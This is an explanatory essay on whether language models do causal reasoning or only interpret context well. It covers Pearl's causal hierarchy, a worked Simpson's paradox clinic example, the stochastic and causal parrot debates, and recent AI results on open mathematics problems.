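# Context interpretation and causal reasoning in language models

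## What is the difference between reading a context well and reasoning about causes?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A model's context is the text it is given when it answers, including the user's instructions, any documents and earlier conversation. Models are very good at working out what kind of response a context calls for. Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Researchers disagree about how far skill at interpreting contexts also gives a model the ability to reason about causes, and this disagreement matters most when a model has to plan or choose an action.

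### How a language model is made

Developers build a model in stages, and the first, pre-training, uses by far the most text. A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any context it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the phrase "The quick brown fox". Training should make "jumps" the most probable of the 32,000 and then, once "jumps" has joined the context, should do the same for "over". In symbols, the model learns an estimate of

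P(next token | context)

where the bar means "given". The measure of error, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) sets out formally, is the average over a text of −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens). A model that gave "jumps" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7 at that point; with a probability of 0.01 the penalty would be 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, so as to lower the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, this goes on for weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. The idea itself is old. *RLP* (2025), a paper about a possible addition to the method, traces it to Claude Shannon's work of 1951 and describes it as still the dominant objective.

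Predicting text well takes more than knowing which phrases are common. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for multiplying large numbers. The paper also includes a story, completed by a model, in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A plausible ending depends on David wanting the job and Linda not knowing that he does. So "it only predicts the next word" correctly describes what a model is trained to do, but doesn't specify what the model computes to do it.

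Further training turns the raw predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective and changes only the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, the response receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Adding reinforcement learning can change what a model manages to learn. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model had to predict whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning did better than next-token prediction alone.

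Two more abilities operate when someone uses a trained model, without changing its weights. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the context. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, and developers now train models to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two replies to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and then gave a strained interpretation of each line to fit that answer. A model with a chain of thought checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing the coffee bean.

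### Reading a context

Context interpretation here means inferring the task, speaker or situation from the context and writing what fits it. Suppose a user types only "Dear Mrs Hall, thank you for letting us know that Tom was ill on Monday." A good continuation is a courteous sentence about the lessons Tom missed. The line doesn't mention a school or a parent, but letters that begin like this are mostly from a school to a parent.

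Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this sort of inference into mathematics. Their example is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it specifically to learn from lists of examples. On their account the ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography stays a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts it well has to infer the hidden "concept" that shapes the whole document. Faced with a prompt, the model does the same again. For a finite list of concepts:

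P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts, and each new example shifts weight towards the concept that fits all the examples so far, until one concept dominates. The prompt is an odd document, since real biographies move from nationality to occupation, not to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh this oddity. The proof covers a simplified world of artificial documents. In experiments on such documents, models did learn from context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Later work extends this idea: *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found behaviour that matches this kind of inference in three different settings, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature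 of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) formulates a version for large models in practical use.

Every term in the formula is a conditional probability, which describes what is likely to follow given the text. The hidden concept concerns the kind of document being read. This inference can go wrong when a context resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail that matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from research on how models handle other people's beliefs. In the classic test story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the reader has to say where the owner will look for it. When researchers changed such stories so that the owner's belief was true, models still tended to answer as if it were false.

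### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the standard language for describing causes. Its central concept is the structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how direct causes and chance produce each variable. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), uses the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together. In the chapter's model, temperature and chance determine sales in one equation and crime in another. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate whether or not one affects the other.

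A police chief who sees high ice cream sales can expect more crime that week, but closing the ice cream shops won't change the amount of crime. In the model, closing the shops means replacing the equation for sales with "sales = low" and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this kind of change as do(X = x), which means setting X to x rather than observing that X equals x. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have across the whole population if everyone's X were set to x.

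Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what goes with what, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if we act, such as whether a headache will go if we take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. Pearl claims that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of observation alone can settle what an intervention would do. He placed the machine learning of the time, including deep learning, at the level of association. That judgement was about systems fitted to passively collected data, and it predates today's language models.

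### Two hundred patients

An invented example shows how much seeing and doing can differ. A clinic has records of 200 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Its doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| Illness | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| Severe | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
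| All | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

The treatment looks harmful in the bottom row, where the recovery rate is 19 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones. It looks helpful in the rows above, where the recovery rate for treated patients is 10 points higher among mild cases and 15 points higher among severe ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

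The structural causal model for the clinic has three equations. Chance determines severity. Severity and chance determine who gets the treatment. Treatment, severity and chance together determine who recovers. Severity is thus a confounder, and the overall recovery rates mix its influence with that of the drug. Written out, each overall rate is an average of the rates for mild and severe patients:

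P(recovery | treated) = 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.55

P(recovery | untreated) = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.74

The weights are the trouble. Of the treated patients 80% were severely ill, against 20% of the untreated. Now suppose that the clinic treats everyone. This replaces the equation for treatment and leaves the rest of the model as it was, so half the patients are still severely ill and each group responds to the drug as before. The weights become one half each:

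P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.575

Treating everyone would bring recovery to 70%, and treating no one would leave it at 57.5%. The drug helps, by 12.5 points on average. The calculation is an instance of what Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

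Here Z is the confounder and the sum runs over its values. The ordinary conditional probability has P(Z = z | X = x) as its last factor instead, which accounts for the difference between 55% and 70%. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) describes the same remedy as reweighting, in which the analyst gives extra weight to untreated patients who were severely ill and treated patients who were mildly ill, until the two groups are comparable.

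All this depends on the causal story, which the counts do not contain. Suppose the rows of the table, with the same counts, instead recorded blood pressure at the end of the study, with "low" in place of "mild" and "high" in place of "severe", and that nothing about the patients had influenced who got the drug. The drug itself would then have put 80% of the patients who took it into the group that does badly. The bottom row, 55% against 74%, would be the right comparison, and the clinic should stop using the drug. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide the harm. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, concludes more generally that when the same data support opposite actions under two causal stories, the choice between them must depend on something other than statistics.

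The surrounding text often supplies part of the information that causal reasoning needs. For example, a careful reader can learn from a description whether a column records severity on admission or blood pressure on discharge. Causal reasoning also requires working out from that description which calculation applies, and carrying it out.

Answering a counterfactual question requires still more. Suppose a severely ill patient went untreated and did not recover, and we want to know whether the drug would have saved her. One version of the recovery equation gives each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient recovers if the number is below the recovery rate for her severity and treatment. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) uses equations of essentially this form for a similar case, with the patient's sex in place of severity. Our patient's number must have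 been above 0.30, and the drug would have saved her if it was below 0.45, so the chance is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. But the equation could instead use two unrelated random numbers, one for recovery with the drug and one for recovery without it, and then the chance is 45%. Both versions reproduce every figure in the table and predict the same result for any clinical trial, because no trial can observe one patient both with and without the drug.

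### Stating, inferring and using causal facts

Someone who says that a language model understands causes may mean that it states causal facts correctly, infers new causal facts from evidence, or uses causal facts to choose actions. The clinic example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false, though people often treat them as the same claim.

A model trained on many textbook accounts of Simpson's paradox can explain that severity of illness distorts comparisons between treated and untreated patients. The explanation is correct and may be useful, but it takes only recall and a good reading of what the question calls for. To show inference, the model would have to start from the 200 records of an unfamiliar drug, with a note on what the rows mean, and arrive at 70% and 57.5%. It would also have to reverse its advice when the note changes from severity to blood pressure.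 *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction. Its "level-1" reasoning reuses causal knowledge from the training text, and its "level-2" reasoning resembles how people work out something new. The models it tested did well on questions about common knowledge but struggled to discover new causal relations or estimate causal quantities. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that models in an earlier study likewise succeeded with known relations but failed with new ones that they had to infer from statistical evidence.

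More recent evidence is less one-sided. In *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, Prasad and Obeid Guzman (2026) used language models' predictions to infer causal relations from just two sequences of events. On several data sets, their method did better than standard causal discovery algorithms, even though it worked from shorter sequences. Researchers built this procedure on a model's predictions, which is somewhat different from a model reaching a causal conclusion when a user asks for one. Still, the result is evidence against the view that these models hold nothing causal beyond what they can recite.

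Using causal facts is a further step, and a model can work out the right answer but fail to act on it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), Gemma2 27B, a fairly small Google model, had to press buttons with unknown average payouts to collect the largest total. Its instructions were to use a standard algorithm that scores each button on its payouts so far, with a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried. The model's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In the clinic, the equivalent failure would be to work out 70% against 57.5% and then withhold the drug. Conversely, reinforcement learning might train a model to prescribe the drug because prescribing earned reward, without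 giving it a correct account of why the drug works.

*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible explanations for such gaps between knowing and doing. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unprompted, or it may hold the relevant information in a form that doesn't influence which actions it selects. The book proposes testing these explanations by altering what a model represents internally while it is acting and seeing whether its actions change. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried something close to this with a model that had to fetch a key and pass a locked door in a small grid of cells. In three cases they examined, the model had chosen a blocked direction, even though it correctly reported that the direction was blocked when asked separately. When they transplanted reasoning text from another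 decision, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Direct edits to its internal activity during the reasoning affected its actions much less.

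## Do language models do anything beyond fitting their answers to the context?

The best-known negative answer comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as systems that string likely words together without reference to what the words mean. According to the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Alexander Koller had claimed a year earlier that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models soon did, but the phrase "stochastic parrots" has survived, partly because people use it for different claims. The essay points out that some critics use it to say that models are simple, while others are more concerned with who is accountable for what models write.

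One version of the claim, that models only repeat common sequences of words, is easy to test. Suppose the context is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". In ordinary text, 11 nearly always follows "8 + 3 =". But both completed sums are one too high, so a model that has picked up the pattern should answer 12. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) reports that Llama 3 70B answers 12. The paper also describes an experiment in which the context defined an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", as indulging in frivolity. After that one definition, models correctly interpreted new uses of the phrase, though it cannot have been in their training data.

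These results are evidence against copying, but not against the broader claim that a model writes whatever is likely to come next, because 12 is the likely continuation after two sums that are one too high. The Llama model in the example was a base model, meaning it had only been pre-trained. Bonial and colleagues concede in an appendix that nothing about base models alone distinguishes their account from the parrot account.

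### Extrapolation that the context directs

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial first proposed that account in 2025, calling it context-directed extrapolation. They place it between the parrot claim and the claim that large models have developed advanced, humanlike reasoning. Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial offer further support from linguistics in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*.

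Because language models are machine learning systems, Bonial and colleagues assume that they solve tasks as other such systems do, by extrapolating from patterns in their training data, unless contrary evidence turns up. They use "extrapolating" in the statistical sense of estimating values outside the known data from a relationship observed within it. Their evidence includes work on copying. Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022 that if B follows A in a string of random tokens, a model that sees A again will write B. This looks like a general procedure that would work for any tokens, but in 2025 Niu and colleagues found that it works less well for tokens that are rare in the training data. Their finding fits the assumption that models extrapolate, although a general procedure might also make more mistakes with tokens that the model represents poorly.

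They then argue that the context selects which patterns to extend. In one of their examples, a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the reader must use four clues to work out that the black book is leftmost. Base models fail at such puzzles unless the context includes solved examples. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, can solve them from the question alone. Lu and colleagues (2024) ran about 1,000 experiments and found a large overlap between the tasks that base models solve from examples and the tasks that instruction-tuned models solve without them. This suggests that instruction tuning mostly gives a model a new way of finding the relevant patterns. This part of the argument is well supported and close to what Xie and colleagues proved for their artificial documents.

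The conclusion about reasoning relies on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to set educational objectives. Its revised version has six levels, each requiring the ones before it: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyse, Evaluate and Create. For example, a student at the Understand level can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar verbs, while a linguist at the Apply level can use the same knowledge to work out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language. Bonial and colleagues argue that models reach Understand but not Apply, which would exclude the higher levels as well. Their main reason is that the examples in a context already display the generalisation the task needs. The person who chose the examples has already applied the knowledge, so the model only has to recognise what the examples have in common.

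This is the weakest step. Nobody told the Llama model to add one, so it had to find the rule from two cases and apply it to a third, which is a very small version of the linguist's job. A question asked without examples doesn't show an instruction-tuned model any generalisation. The direct evidence of failure is also old. In a 2023 study, the best model scored 0.4 on a test of recognising social blunders, such as telling a host who has just baked an apple pie that you dislike apple pie, while children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82. The best models in that study belonged to the Flan-T5 family, which is tiny by current standards.

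### What could refute the account

According to the 2026 version of the paper, its account would be "incomplete" if a model kept up its performance at the Apply level while changes to the context explicitly ruled out help from training data. An appendix sets two conditions for testing Apply: memory must not be a likely explanation of the model's success, and that success must not be attributable to extrapolation guided by the context.

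The condition about memory is reasonable, and researchers can often check it, but the one about extrapolation is much harder to meet. Every model has had training and every prompt gives some guidance, so a defender of the account could attribute any success to the combination. The account is testable only if it limits how far extrapolation can reach.

Bonial and colleagues make two predictions that might supply one. They expect results on Apply-level tests to vary widely when the training data gives weak or ambiguous guidance, even if the same model does well at remembering and understanding. They also expect that rewording a task without changing its meaning will alter results more than keeping the surface wording and disrupting the cue that selects the relevant pattern. This second prediction doesn't seem to follow, because if the cue selects the pattern, disrupting it should affect results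 the most.

Their practical advice is better than their predictions, and a researcher who rejects the theory could still use all of it. They recommend that test designers include small edits that reverse the correct answer, rename the people and things in a question, and report how much scores vary between paraphrases.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu and colleagues had already built tests of this type in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by changing a background assumption in familiar tasks. They called the results counterfactual variants, though these have little to do with Pearl's counterfactual questions about what would have happened to a particular patient. One variant was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The answer to 35 + 47 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, and carrying the 1 brings the other column to 8.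 Another variant asked what follows from premises that conflict with common sense. Planning researchers do something similar when they give unfamiliar names to the actions in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

The large models of the time did clearly worse on variants of the tasks than on the originals, but still better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that much of the models' skill depended on the usual form of each task. Bonial and colleagues go further and treat the drop as evidence that models can't apply what they know.

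The scores don't support that much. The models did better than chance on the variants, so some of the skill did carry over. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. The training data also includes some base 9, so the test reduces the influence of memory without removing it. The study tested models from before developers began training them to write long chains of thought, and written steps help most on tasks like adding column by column. The 2026 version of the paper still relies on this study for its counterfactual evidence and gives no scores for later models. For later models, the most demanding tests of whether a model can use old knowledge on a new problem now come from mathematics.

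### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is hard to know that nobody has solved it. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column of a website that tracks them, mostly through a kind of literature search. In one case, two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to eleven more. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it belongs to the category Remember.

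In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the conjectured limit, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like this an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported results on ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade.

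On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% and solutions to special cases at another 27%. The proof checker Lean had completely verified 42%, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time the paper was written. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the rest were general proofs. One concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, no one had been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width.

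*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the hypothesis on November 20.

Whether this counts as Apply depends more on how the proofs work than on how famous the problems were. The mathematician Roman Sauer described one case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite technique of Sauer's, used in an earlier paper on curvature, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory. The same technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as problems could be. Even an unflattering description of the zeta result supports calling this Apply. Leech and colleagues note that, besides proving a new sieve, the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

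Even if the models only recombined techniques from their training data, they would still meet the definition of Apply that Bonial and colleagues adopt, which is solving a new problem with previously learned information. The person who wrote the prompt couldn't have done the necessary generalisation, because that person didn't know the solution.

### Search, checkable answers and written reasoning

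A defender of the thesis can reply that the language model didn't do this alone. Perhaps a program searched through huge numbers of attempts, or reinforcement learning on checkable answers added abilities that training on text can't give, or the result came from the long written reasoning.

Search explains less of these mathematical results than one might expect. OpenAI described the model behind the unit-distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement that the ten later results needed about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, although people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Results in the October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing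 each, which Leech and colleagues take to rule out swarms of thousands of agents. The zeta result was an exception and probably took far more.

A fairer objection is that these successes were selected from many failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made no progress on roughly nine in ten. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research questions right in June. These results are good reasons not to rely on a model for any particular problem. But a few hundred successes are enough to contradict the thesis that models can't reach Apply, however many failures there were.

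Training on checkable answers probably mattered a great deal. It rewards a model for reaching correct results by methods that no one may have written down. Bonial and colleagues allow for this by counting whatever a model learns in post-training among the "priors" it extrapolates from. But this reduces their thesis to little more than the claim that a trained model depends on its training.

Written reasoning causes a different problem for Bonial and colleagues' argument that in-context learning always limits a model to what the user's examples supply. When a model writes out an attempt, finds an error and tries something else, each step joins the context and guides the next. The model has then written most of the context that directs its extrapolation, so it is no longer limited to what it can get from the user's examples.

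They do exclude agents, models with tools and hybrid systems from their claims, and the thesis may well hold for a base model answering in one go. But a model that writes a long proof is still producing text from text, and their discussion of post-trained models explicitly includes those that write reasoning traces. The conclusion that such models don't reach Apply is no longer tenable. The premises can stay, because a model can reason even if training supplies the material, the context selects from it, and results get less reliable where the material is thin.

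Success in mathematics is weaker evidence that a model can reason about causes. A proof follows from axioms, so a mathematician never has to ask how the data came about, which was the whole difficulty in the clinic example.

### Explanations and their appearance

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that models perform abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that best explains some observations. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained, although a sprinkler would explain the wet lawn equally well. A more careful reasoner compares several explanations. Footprints by the window and a missing laptop might mean that a friend borrowed the laptop and left through the window, but a broken lock makes burglary the better guess.

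Floridi and colleagues accept that models suggest plausible explanations and often choose the best one from a list. They attribute this to the training text, which contains a vast number of human explanations. They say a model asked who first walked on the moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most commonly follow the question, and a model prompted to think step by step imitates how people set out their reasoning. On this view, a model produces hypotheses but never tests them against reality.

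The point about testing is fair for a model that can only write, since it can't go outside and look for a sprinkler. The claim that no inference takes place is harder to sustain. It can't rest on the fact that models work with probabilities, because Floridi and colleagues themselves say that a probabilistic network for medical diagnosis effectively infers the best explanation of a patient's symptoms. They also report a view among philosophers that choosing the best explanation comes down to finding the hypothesis with the highest probability given the evidence:

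P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning has the same structure, where the prompt is the evidence and the hidden concept is the hypothesis. If that account is roughly right for large models, predicting text already involves something like abduction. But this abduction is about what sort of document the text is, and a model could be excellent at it without having a good way to decide why the lawn is wet.

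### Text and its surroundings

Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* approaches the same gap from the philosophy of language. Linguists call the text around a word "co-text", and Durt reserves "context" for everything that gives the word its meaning, including the situation, the speaker's purpose and the experience that speaker and listener share. For example, a reader can't tell from the sentence "This is a very insightful paper" alone whether it is praise or sarcasm. A model's instructions, documents and conversation are all co-text in this sense.

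Durt's main opponent is the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argues that knowing how words connect is already a way of knowing what they mean. For example, a person who has never seen a shehnai learns something from hearing that it resembles an Indian oboe. Durt replies that this works because the person already knows about instruments and music, and that someone who knew only relations between meaningless symbols would learn nothing from one more relation. Durt also thinks that adding cameras or microphones wouldn't help a model, because their signals would reach it as more co-text.

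As it stands, that last step would also apply to people, since a brain receives nothing but nerve signals. Durt therefore needs some further difference between people and models. The proposed difference, that people live in a world which already matters to them before they can speak, is difficult to test. However, Durt does not endorse the parrot claim. People write in real situations, and the patterns in their writing reflect those situations, so calculations on co-text can make up for a surprising amount of missing context.

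How much language models can make up for missing information varies from case to case. If a clinic's table came without a note on when staff had measured blood pressure, even a skilled reader couldn't work it out from the table. A person could phone the clinic, but a model without tools would have to ask its user or guess.

### Words that make a difference

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, is more optimistic about what a model can get from text. Pietsch asks how models can predict text so well that they seem to have access to causal structure, when they don't use Pearl's mathematics to find it. The proposed answer is the method of difference, an older idea that John Stuart Mill made famous. To find out which switch controls a ceiling light in an unfamiliar room, we flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, the switch is relevant; if not, it is irrelevant,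 at least with the other switches as they are.

In a language model, the words so far play the part of the switches and the next word is the light. Training shows the model an enormous number of passages that differ in some words and not in others, and it adjusts the weights until words that make no difference have little influence on the prediction. Networks can also represent combinations. In a sentence about translation, "Hund" should follow only if both "dog" and "German" have appeared. Let x₁ be 1 if "dog" is present and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for "German". Then a single unit that computes

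f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

gives 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Real weights are rarely such tidy numbers, as Pietsch says, but the example establishes that a network can do it.

Pietsch also draws on how developers prepare their data. They delete duplicates, which speeds up training and improves the result, and look for text from as many different sources as possible. Repeated sentences should help models if they learned mainly from repetition, so both practices make more sense if variation is what matters.

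The method strictly requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, meaning that everything else that might be relevant stays the same during the comparison. We can arrange this ourselves with switches, but a model learning from text has to use whatever comparisons people happened to write down. Suppose its training data included the clinic's 200 records. Across all of them, the chance that "recovered" follows drops from 74% to 55% when "untreated" is changed to "treated". Among the records containing "severe", the same change raises it from 30% to 45%. Holding severity constant satisfies the condition and gives the right advice.

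In the blood-pressure version of the example, the same comparison gives the wrong advice. Deciding which circumstances to hold constant therefore requires causal knowledge. Pietsch says that people usually have robust intuitions about which circumstances might be relevant. A model would have to get the equivalent from other text, such as medical writing on what the drug does to blood pressure, and critics who call models "causal parrots" doubt that it can do more than recite such passages.

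## Can a system that only reads text learn what causes what?

The critics who call language models causal parrots start from the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem is about data in general, and it makes precise Pearl's long-standing argument that observation alone can't determine what an intervention would do. During pre-training, a language model only reads text. If reading is a kind of observing, the theorem seems to imply that the model can't gain causal knowledge, however large it becomes.

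### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose we know exactly how often every combination of values occurs in some system when nobody interferes with it. No finite data set could tell us this much. Even so, for every structural causal model A there is another model B such that

Pᴬ(V) = Pᴮ(V), but Pᴬ(Y | do(X = x)) ≠ Pᴮ(Y | do(X = x)) for some X, Y and x

where V stands for all the observed variables together. Perfect observational knowledge therefore always leaves some question about interventions open. Going up one more level, knowledge of every intervention does occasionally settle all the counterfactuals, for example when Y simply copies X. But if someone drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing such an exception would be zero. This is why the theorem states that the levels "almost never" collapse into one another. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in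 *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reached a similar result by a different mathematical route.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small models of a treatment X and recovery Y. Both models use two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, which land on 0 or 1 and stand for hidden facts about a patient.

Model A: X = U₁, and Y = U₂.

In Model B, X = 1 if the coins match, and X = 0 otherwise. Y = 1 if U₁ = 1 or if X and U₂ are both 1, and Y = 0 otherwise.

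| U₁, U₂ | A: treated | A: recovers | A: recovers under do(X = 1) | B: treated | B: recovers | B: recovers under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 0, 1 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, a quarter of patients are treated and recover, a quarter are treated and don't, and the untreated half divides in the same way, so treatment and recovery look unrelated. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 in model A and 3/4 in model B. The difference comes from the patients in the second row, who in model B would recover with the treatment but ordinarily never get it. Hospital records of who was treated and who recovered can't reveal this difference, however long they are kept.

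The theorem applies only when we make no further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field is about which assumptions make causal conclusions possible. In the clinic example, knowing that severity was the only confounder was enough to get the 70% figure from the 200 records. More data of the same kind or more computing power can't replace such assumptions, so on this argument scaling up a model wouldn't help.

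### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept the theorem but point out that the causal assumptions an analyst needs may themselves appear in the data. For example, someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting and analysing measurements from many towns and mountains, or by reading the Wikipedia article.

Their main example is a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. The likely explanation is that wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide everything. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and a second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is wealthy and a third coin lands heads. Then

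P(many laureates | high consumption) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(high consumption)) = 1/4

We can't learn from a table of chocolate and laureates that the second figure is 1/4, because the table would look the same if chocolate really did produce laureates. We could learn it from a sentence stating that wealth explains both. Zečević and colleagues express this by treating the causal graph, the diagram of what directly affects what, as a variable, and they call a model with such variables a "meta" model. Someone who observes the value of that variable by reading it in an article can answer a question about interventions in the original system.

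They then conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the relevant fact and giving that fact as the answer lowered the training error. On this account, the model has still learned a correlation, in this case between questions and the causal statements that tend to accompany them. It will also learn false statements if people write them often enough.

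Zečević and colleagues admit that they haven't proved this. A proof would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text and showing that those facts are the answers that minimize training error. They consider both steps nearly infeasible, so they tested only whether models give the expected facts as answers.

Some of their results count against the conjecture in its literal form. They asked models whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. Without worked examples, three early models, GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, got between 20% and 50% of these questions right. Another set of 15 questions included chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly. Because these things are invented, GPT-4 can't have found the causal links between them in its training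 text.

Zečević and colleagues object that a model given worked examples may only be copying the steps it was shown. They may be right, and the model had surely seen the general pattern in its training text too. But a system that applies a general pattern to causes it has never read about does more than recite facts. The conjecture could still hold if "fact" included general rules, but then it would no longer distinguish models from people who learned the rules of causal inference from a textbook.

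They also argue that learning from measurements counts as understanding, while reading gives only knowledge. But most people who know that mountain tops are cold haven't analysed measurements either, as they more or less concede when they compare models to humans who simply recall this fact. A better reason for caution is that someone who has only read a claim may have no way to check it.

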